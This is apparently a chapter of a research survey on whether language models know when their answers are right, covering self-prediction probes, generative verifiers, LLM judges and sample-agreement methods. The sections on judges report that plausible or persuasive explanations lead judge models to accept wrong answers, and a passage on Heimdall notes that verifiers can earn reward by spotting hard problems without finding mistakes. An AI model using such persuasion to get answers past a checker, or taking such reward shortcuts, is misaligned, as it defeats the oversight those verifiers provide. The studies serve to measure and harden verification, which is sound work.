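Results are mixed on whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model would, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families of models do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Neither result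 establishes whether a model is better at judging if its own answers are correct, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model.

### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general question difficulty using two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The team trained a P(IK) classifier from each model on that model's own TriviaQA results, then looked at the test questions that only one of the models answered correctly (650 for A and 826 for B).

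Each classifier gave slightly higher scores, on average, to questions only its own model got right than to questions only the other model got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The scores therefore reflected something specific to each model, but this may not have been privileged access, because each classifier had learned from its own model's grades. An outsider given A's grades could also have learned which topics A is weak in.

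In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues dealt with this problem by training classifiers from both models on the same grades. The starting model made no difference when predicting A's results (AUROC 0.863 either way), but the classifier that started from B predicted B's results better than the one that started from A (0.872 against 0.846). They called the findings mixed but encouraging.

One complication is that B may simply have been a better starting point for any classifier, which would hide an advantage for A on its own results and exaggerate B's. Averaging the two differences cancels out any such general strength:

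½ × [(0.8633 − 0.8631) + (0.8717 − 0.8460)] ≈ 0.013

So the experiment suggests a self-prediction advantage of about 0.013 in AUROC. With only one pair of models, that could easily be chance.

### Comparing self-prediction with an outsider

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this kind of test on more and newer models, and concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Each model wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with the answer key graded them. The researchers then finetuned models to say whether a given model's answer was right, using about 10,000 graded examples. They used three kinds of input:

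- **Question only:** the predictor has to forecast whether the named model will answer correctly, as in P(IK).
- **Question and answer choice:** the predictor also sees which letter the model chose.
- **Full response:** the predictor sees everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and wording.

For the comparison of self-prediction with prediction by an outsider, they used the first and third. The AUROCs for their closest match in size were:

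| Model whose answers are judged | Predictor | Question only | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When shown the full response, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, and its lead was larger on Llama's answers than on its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. The question-only condition was meant to remove that advantage by leaving no answer to compare with the truth, and the two predictors were closer in that condition.

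Averaged as above, self-prediction for models A and B is ahead by about 0.01 when the predictor sees only the question, and behind by about 0.02 when it sees the full response. For a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding differences are about 0.01 ahead and 0.01 behind. Differences this small may be noise, but the full-response results, which are the relevant ones for judging a finished answer, give no evidence that a model judges its own answers better than another model would.

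To rule out the possibility that training had hidden self-knowledge the models started with, Xiao and colleagues had five models judge their own and one another's answers without finetuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844, the lowest being for its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that checkers are more likely to accept wrong answers that resemble their own.

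But a model can miss its own mistakes just because they are subtle. On difficult open-ended mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions. GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions, so the difficulty was not specific to self-checking. Gemini did show some preference for its own correct solutions, accepting 93% of them but only 85% of GPT-5's correct solutions.

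### One classifier for eight models

If another model can predict a model's mistakes as well as the model itself can, a classifier can learn from many models' graded answers. Xiao and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3B to 72B parameters. The prompt named the model that had written each answer. They compared this classifier with P(True) from the model being judged, and with a Qwen3-8B classifier trained only on that model's answers.

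| Model judged | P(True): AUROC | ECE | One model's record: AUROC | ECE | Eight models' records: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707 | 0.197 | 0.811 | 0.037 | 0.865 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.200 | 0.803 | 0.029 | 0.849 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
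| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.861 | 0.074 | 0.876 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The large lead over P(True) mostly shows the value of graded answers, which P(True) doesn't use. The comparison between the two trained classifiers is a better test of self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results better when trained on eight models' records (AUROC 0.867) than when trained on its own record alone (0.835). The comparison is unequal, because the eight-model classifier had eight times as many graded answers to learn from. Training the single-model classifiers for longer did not close the gap, which suggests that the extra answers made the difference.

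The classifiers were more accurate when given the chosen letter as well as the question, and more accurate again when given the full response. The letter lets a classifier compare the answer with its own knowledge. Adding it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the eight-model classifier but only 4 for a single-model one. The full response adds clues from phrasing, such as whether the model wrote "I believe the answer is 4" or just "4". The name of the model that wrote the answer mattered less. Removing it from the question-and-choice version lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, while AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

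The classifier generalized better to new models than to new subjects. When trained on MMLU and tested on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a classifier trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 vs. 0.895), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.105 vs. 0.023). Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that tests like these can miss real self-knowledge. For example, Gemma's hidden states might contain a private signal of whether Gemma will recall a fact. If Llama mostly knows the same facts, a probe can use Gemma's signal to predict Llama's success. Llama's own hidden states would then seem to add nothing, even if they also contained a private signal.

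They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether its answers would be right. These probes used the same grades for training and differed only in which model's hidden states they read. Each probe read the states at the end of the question, before any answer.

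On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's states, much as Xiao and colleagues had found. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then succeed by predicting whether the outside model was right and giving the opposite prediction for the model being judged.

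On factual questions where the models disagreed, the probe on a model's own states beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics. A possible explanation is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model learned in training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which is consistent with it coming from memory retrieval.

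The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to be a share of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect AUROC, not a gain of 0.05. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside model, the raw AUROC gains for the three original models were 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at each probe's best layer.

The probes were also close to guessing on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of roughly 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Part of that gain may come from how the questions were chosen. If an outside probe relies on the outside model's private signal, that signal will be misleading whenever one model is right and the other is wrong. The self-probe can then score higher because the outside probe does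 worse. This would still be evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret.

A system also can't select these questions in normal use, because finding out which model was right requires an answer key. The probes never receive an answer as input, so the experiment supports a small private advantage in predicting success but doesn't show one in judging finished answers.

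### What models say about themselves

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions. They then compared the replies with the models' results on six benchmarks. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on each question, without first trying to answer it, beyond what any model could tell from the question.

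On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes". Moran and Whiting then compared each pair of models to see whether the one that said "yes" did better on a question than the one that said "no". They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.037 on general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, even this small correlation disappeared.

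The MATH problems were only an apparent exception. Their τ of 0.072 persisted among models of similar accuracy, but the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their reply on the attempt. This can produce a useful score, but it is ordinary problem-solving and requires no self-knowledge.

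In a further test, Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as a score. In six of seven cases, the average reply of all the models predicted a model's results better than its own 20 replies did. For GPT-4o on MATH, the AUROC was 0.742 for the average and 0.630 for GPT-4o's own replies. Averaging over many models removes individual quirks, so the average can predict better even if each model's replies contain a little extra information about its own results.

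These findings can be reconciled with those of Ashuach and colleagues. The two teams agree on mathematics, where neither found private knowledge. On facts, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on hidden states, while Moran and Whiting recorded yes-or-no replies, and a weak signal in the hidden states may never affect the reply. Moran and Whiting's data suggest that replies leave information unused. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier did better than the model's repeated replies by using surface features of the question and of the reasoning before the reply, such as counts of "maybe" and "wait". On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC for a Gemini Flash model was 0.788, while the model's own replies scored 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The two teams also used different models, so a firmer answer would require running both tests on the same models.

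A private signal in the hidden states would not necessarily show that the model introspects either. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because the model must also represent its internal state as its own. They give the example of a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network exceeds a threshold, which could be accurate without monitoring anything. Similarly, some pattern of activations might accompany successful recall, and a probe could use it to predict a right answer even if the model has no representation of what it knows.

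## Does writing a critique before the verdict improve the estimate?

When a model gives only a short verdict, it seems to leave out some of what it could work out about an answer. Writing a critique first gives it room to redo a sum or compare a claim with the question, and gives people reasons they can check. The system still has to turn the critique into a score. There is good evidence that writing a critique first improves scores when developers train a verifier for mathematics. The evidence is much weaker for general-purpose models that only follow a prompt, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can make their scores worse.

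### Detecting an error without being able to name it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well a model detects flaws with how well it describes them. The models' main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The researchers finetuned each OpenAI model to write summaries, detect whether a summary had any flaw, and write critiques. Because the same model learned all three tasks, any information it has about a mistake when summarising should also be available when it writes a critique.

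They defined three quantities:

- **G (generator):** the average quality of one sampled answer.
- **D (discriminator):** the quality of the answer chosen from N samples by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether each has a flaw.
- **C (critique):** the quality of the answer chosen from N samples by the severity of their critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw wins.

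The main results used two samples. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a model's answers are right (G). A perfect choice between two samples would then be right 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Suppose also that the discriminator's choice is right 56% of the time (D) and the choice by critique 50% (C). D is 16 points above G, so the model can tell to some extent when its answers are poor. C is 10 points above G, so its critiques help in choosing answers. The remaining 6 points between C and D represent flaws that the model can detect but can't explain to a person. Because all three quantities compare answers to the same question, none of them depends on calibration.

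The discriminator and the critiques both scored above the generator, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Critiques did worse than the discriminator on the summaries and on 3-SAT, a puzzle of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique of a 3-SAT answer only has to name a clause that fails. Critiques did better than the discriminator on six-digit addition and on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. As models improved, the gap between critiques and the discriminator on the summaries stayed about the same.

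A person, or a program in the synthetic tasks, checked each critique, but the discriminator's judgments had no such check. The model could therefore guess at a flaw without penalty if the guess was bad. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains why C beat the discriminator on some tasks. People made better choices when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but their choices still seemed worse than the discriminator's.

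A model may detect an error it can't explain because it relies on a pattern that is associated with errors but doesn't show what is wrong. People can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph at a glance, yet struggle to say why a particular cat is not a dog. With the summaries, the discriminator might recognise one writer's style and have learned that this person's summaries often have flaws. Its estimate would then be useful, but it wouldn't identify a specific flaw.

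A score based only on the critique would lose this kind of information. The model-written critiques still helped people find flaws that had been deliberately hidden in summaries. Of the readers who had critiques, 45% found the flaw, compared with 27% of those who didn't.

### Averaging several written checks

Generative verifiers combine a written analysis with the probability of a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, described the procedure as follows:

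1. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, and writes an analysis that goes through the solution step by step.
2. The text ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the program reads the probability that the next token is "Yes".
3. The program repeats this K times, with a newly sampled analysis each time, and averages the probabilities.

The score is therefore

score = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, analysis k)

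Suppose the verifier checks a wrong solution three times, each time writing an analysis and then giving a probability that the solution is right. It finds an arithmetic slip in two of the checks and gives 0.04 and 0.02. In the third it misses the slip and gives 0.93. The solution's score is the average, 0.33. A right solution to the same problem gets 0.97, 0.91 and 0.40, for a score of 0.76, so best-of-N returns the right one. If it had used only the third check of each, it would have returned the wrong one.

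The average estimates the probability of "Yes" across all the analyses the verifier might write. More samples reduce the effect of one unlucky analysis, but they don't help with an error that the verifier overlooks nearly every time.

To get analyses with reliable verdicts for training the verifier, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro analyze solutions to GSM8K problems and kept the analyses whose verdict matched the solution's grade. This filter alone let through many poor analyses, because a guessed verdict is right half the time. The analyses improved when Gemini could also see a solution with the correct answer. The verifier itself never saw this reference solution, because it wouldn't have one when checking new answers.

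One GSM8K solution shows how writing an analysis can help a verifier catch an error. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The solution applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42. A verifier trained only to output a score gave this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier, which worked out the price of the bundle in its analysis, gave it 0.0015.

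The gains also carried over to harder mathematics, although both verifiers had been trained only on grade-school problems. The table below shows accuracy on four sets of MMLU questions, with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator.

| MMLU subject | Single answer | Score-only verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
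| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The generative verifier's lead over the score-only verifier is small but grows as problems get harder. On MATH, the generative verifier needed 5 candidate solutions to match the accuracy that the score-only verifier reached with 32.

The written analysis seems to account for most of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, it did only about as well as the score-only verifier or slightly better. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write its own checks, chose solutions less well than the smaller Gemma models trained for the job, even though it also voted over 32 analyses. The comparison with the score-only verifier is unequal in computation, because 32 written analyses take far more than one score. The comparison also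 measures only selection and classification, not whether the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

### Heimdall and repeated verification

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) used no example analyses. It trained a ByteDance reasoning model by reinforcement learning to judge solutions to competition problems. The model received 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could develop its own way of checking.

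The training set excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. With those included, a verifier can earn points by recognising hard problems, without looking for the mistake. Training on the full set gave clearly worse results.

During training, Heimdall's analyses became longer and its accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini reached 80.9% on the same solutions. Taking the majority verdict of up to 64 analyses raised Heimdall's accuracy to 97.5%. The same method reached 96.0% on AIME 2025, which is a fairer test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model.

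Heimdall checks whether each step of a solution follows from the previous ones, and also works backward by testing a conclusion against the conditions of the problem, for instance by checking a proposed formula against the third term of a sequence. Although it was trained only on problems with a final answer, it also correctly judged 9 of 10 olympiad proofs, missing an error in one of the eight flawed ones.

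Accuracy levelled off as the number of analyses grew, because Heimdall made the remaining mistakes repeatedly. These mistakes were not always on the hardest problems. For example, Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the generator solved in 67% of its attempts.

To choose a final answer, Shi and Jin group the solutions by answer and apply a rule they call Pessimistic Verification. If the generator writes N solutions and Heimdall checks each one M times, the rule picks the answer a with the highest value of

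r(a) − α · ln(N·M) / (Nₐ·M + 1)

Here r(a) is the share of checks that accept solutions ending in a, Nₐ is the number of such solutions, and α is a constant, set to 0.1. The second term penalizes answers that received few checks.

Suppose there are 16 solutions with one check each. Ten solutions give the answer 12, and nine of them pass. One gives 15 and passes. The other five fail. The answer 15 has the higher r, at 1.0 compared with 0.9 for 12. But its penalty is 0.1 × 2.77/2, or 0.139, while the penalty for 12 is 0.1 × 2.77/11, or 0.025. The adjusted values are 0.861 for 15 and 0.875 for 12, so the rule returns 12. With many checks per solution, the penalties shrink and the choice depends mainly on r. With a very large α, the rule becomes a majority vote. The adjusted value is only for ranking answers, and r(a) is closer to an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

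A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 54.2% of AIME 2025 problems with a single answer, and majority voting levelled off at 70%. Pessimistic Verification reached 83.3% with 256 solutions per problem, each checked 64 times by the verifier Heimdall. Choosing a correct solution whenever one existed would have reached 93.3%, or three more of the 30 problems. Four problems each had only one correct solution among the 256. Heimdall identified it for one problem but failed on the other three, which all required spatial reasoning, a weakness of the model Heimdall was built from. A longer analysis is of limited use when the verifier lacks the skill the problem requires.

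### Training the rating to be calibrated

Heimdall's reward depends only on the final yes or no, so it gives no credit for being unsure. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, rewarded calibrated ratings instead. Their verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B, reads two solutions to the same problem, reasons about both, and rates each from 0 to 10. They convert a rating v into a probability and reward it by cross-entropy, where c is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one:

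p = 0.1 + 0.08 · v

reward = c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)

The penalty for giving a wrong solution a 10 is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for giving it a 5. If a solution has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at p = 0.7, which corresponds to a rating of 7.5. The best rating divided by ten is therefore slightly more extreme than the true probability. Any solution with at least a 90% chance of being right should get a 10.

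Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every solution a 10, and about half the solutions were right whatever their rating. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and the share of right solutions at each rating was close to what the rating implied. Garg and colleagues did not train a version that rates solutions without reasoning first, so the improvement may come mainly from the reward.

The verifier also became much better at recognising when both solutions were wrong. Counting agreement doesn't help when the two wrong answers match, as they often do. Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the same wrong answer on problems it failed in all 16 attempts.

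Its written reasons were less clearly useful than its ratings. When Garg and colleagues gave the reasons to another model along with the two solutions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 65% to 71%, a gain of about two problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 77% to 76%.

### When the judge reads the generator's reasoning

Many systems use a general-purpose model, usually called a judge, as a verifier and show it the generator's reasoning along with the answer. This could help if the reasoning contains a visible mistake. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten judges with and without the reasoning.

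The table covers 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, of which the generator, Qwen3-8B, answered 23.2% correctly. It shows how often the judges misjudged wrong answers and right answers separately, with the rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
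| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers once they could read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer, and its overall agreement with the grades rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. But Claude also rejected many more right answers, and a stricter judge does better on a set where three in four answers are wrong. If half the answers had been right and the judges' error rates on right and wrong answers had stayed the same, reading the reasoning would have raised Claude's overall error from about 19% to 26% and slightly lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's, from 27% to 24%.

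The result on GSM8K, where 94% of the generator's answers were right, is misleading in the opposite way. Reading the reasoning raised the Qwen3-8B judge's agreement with the grades from 75.2% to 94.6%, mostly because the judge then accepted almost every answer, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones.

Even the strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, perhaps because its arguments are plausible even when wrong. Fluency alone also affects acceptance. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same.

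Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect with questions about images, including medical scans and charts. They kept each answer fixed and changed only its explanation. Without an explanation, 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. The judges rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as a plain justification, and the judges rejected 29.9%.

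The judges also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to about 12%. To find out whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

criterion = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

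The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means the judge accepts answers more readily. The average criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while discriminability did not clearly change.

This kind of shift can affect a system that abstains when a score falls below a fixed cut-off. If developers set the cut-off using answers without explanations and users then submit answers with them, more wrong answers will pass, even if the judge ranks answers as well as before. Overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since it fell by less than two percentage points in this experiment.

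Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation for a different question made them much stricter, so the judges were responding to apparent support for the answer and not just to the extra text.

### Reading an argument and writing a check

A generator's explanation usually supports its answer whether or not the answer is right. A generative verifier writes its own analysis, and its training favours analyses that end in the correct verdict. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two sets of results. The two cases overlap, though, because a verifier for mathematics also has to read the solution, which is an argument for the answer.

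Developers have dealt with this partly by limiting what the verifier reads. Heimdall and the verifier of Garg and colleagues see only the final write-up, not the generator's long private reasoning. Shi and Jin also had another model summarise Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, because backtracking in them might confuse the verifier. But they found some write-ups too brief, with as little as one sentence before the answer, and expect fuller explanations to make checking easier. A verifier can recompute the extra steps in mathematics, but an explanation of a factual answer may only add claims that the verifier can't check.

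The judges in the study by Tu and colleagues gave their verdicts without writing anything first. Cai and colleagues tested judges that reasoned before their verdict, using six open models and converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. When there was no explanation to read, reasoning first raised the average rating of wrong answers from 55.5 to 61.9, and that of right answers from 68.5 to 74.6. The gap hardly changed, so reasoning first made these judges more lenient but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a plain explanation then raised the rating of wrong answers by another 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 for judges that gave their verdicts directly.

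Across ten judges, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judges to work out their own answer before looking at the proposed one raised it only to 27.5%. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised it to 30.4%, but also made them reject more right answers. All ten judges were general-purpose models following a prompt. A verifier trained on persuasive wrong answers might resist them better, but neither study tested one.

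## Is checking worth its cost compared with counting how often samples agree?

A system can estimate how likely an answer is to be right without checking it, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many of the answers match. Counting needs no verifier or graded answers, and it works through any interface that returns text. A check therefore has to improve on counting by enough to justify the extra work. Self-checking often doesn't improve on it that much, but a single check by a stronger model can, especially if the system asks for one only when the samples disagree.

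### Agreement and semantic entropy

Self-consistency samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. The share of samples that gave this answer can serve as its score. If six of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the score is 0.6.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. In the original method, a small model tests whether each of two answers implies the other.
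3. Give each group k a probability p_k by adding up the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the samples sum to 1. If the interface hides token probabilities, use the group's share of the samples instead.
4. Compute the entropy, where a higher value means more doubt:

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

Suppose the answer is Canberra in six of the ten samples, Sydney in three and Melbourne in one. Using these shares as probabilities, H is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the four wrong answers were four different cities, Canberra's share would still be 0.6, but H would rise to 1.23.

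The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out that merging different answers makes the entropy too low, while splitting paraphrases makes it too high. If the six Canberra answers came in three wordings, two of each, and the program treated each wording as a different answer, H would be 1.56 instead of 0.90.

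Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, so it can help a system decide when to abstain but can't help it choose between two answers. Both semantic entropy and agreement miss any mistake the model makes consistently. For example, ten samples that all wrongly say "Sydney" have an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0.

### Why the best method varies

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the model's text, using 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Semantic entropy and averaged confidence each used five samples.

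| Model | TriviaQA: confidence stated once | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence, averaged | HotpotQA: confidence stated once | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.692 | 0.824 | 0.847 | 0.705 | 0.799 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.787 | 0.708 | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.749 | 0.856 |

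Semantic entropy was much better than a single stated confidence for Qwen3-30B but clearly worse for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which would make agreement harder to detect.

Averaging the stated confidence over five samples beat both alternatives for every model, here and on a third dataset of questions asked in conversation. The comparison is slightly uneven, because averaging also changes which answer the system returns. Overall, averaging cut ECE from 0.235 to 0.121, but on the conversational questions GPT-5-mini's ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.108. The model was right about 95% of the time and had stated its confidence accurately, so a few inconsistent samples pulled its average confidence too low.

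The benchmark doesn't include P(True), which needs token probabilities. The nearest method in it, BSDetector, asks the model whether its answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and combines the reply with how often samples agree. Its average AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.783 for the best method that only compares samples. In the DINCO experiments, P(True) did slightly better than agreement for one model and clearly worse for another, so the three signals have no fixed ranking.

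The format of the questions also limits how high an AUROC can go. A model sometimes guesses the right option in a multiple-choice test, and nothing in its output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is a and a guess succeeds with probability c, the share of questions it knows is

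k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the highest possible AUROC is

k/a + ½ · (1 − k) · c/a

Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the four-option science questions in GPQA-Diamond right. By this formula it knew only 18% of the answers, and no signal could exceed an AUROC of about 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is weak but better than it looks given that limit.

### What a second sample adds

Each extra sample takes more compute when it contains a long chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty estimates change with more samples, using GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 17 tasks. Each score applies to the majority answer. Stated confidence is averaged over the samples that gave that answer, and the combined score is the unweighted average of stated confidence and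 agreement.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

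Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples gave a higher AUROC than either signal alone with eight. This is probably partly because agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many ties for stated confidence to break. The two signals also correlated least when there were few samples, so each added information the other lacked. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals contributed to the score.

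Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did on some tasks. On legal questions, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On AIME problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.817, though there were only 60 problems.

Del and colleagues also used the extra computation to check the answer. In a separate pass, the model read the full reasoning and rated the answer from 1 to 100. The best of three prompts for this check reached 0.738 in mathematics, compared with 0.732 for the best prompt that asked for a confidence along with the answer. For these models, using a second pass to solve the problem again worked much better than using it to review the first attempt.

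### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Agreement is good evidence only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Althoubi tested whether reasoning changes this tendency, using Qwen3 models of 8B and 32B parameters that can run with reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

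The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n of the samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if five samples are wrong and four of them give the answer 12, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. If all five answers differ, C is 0.

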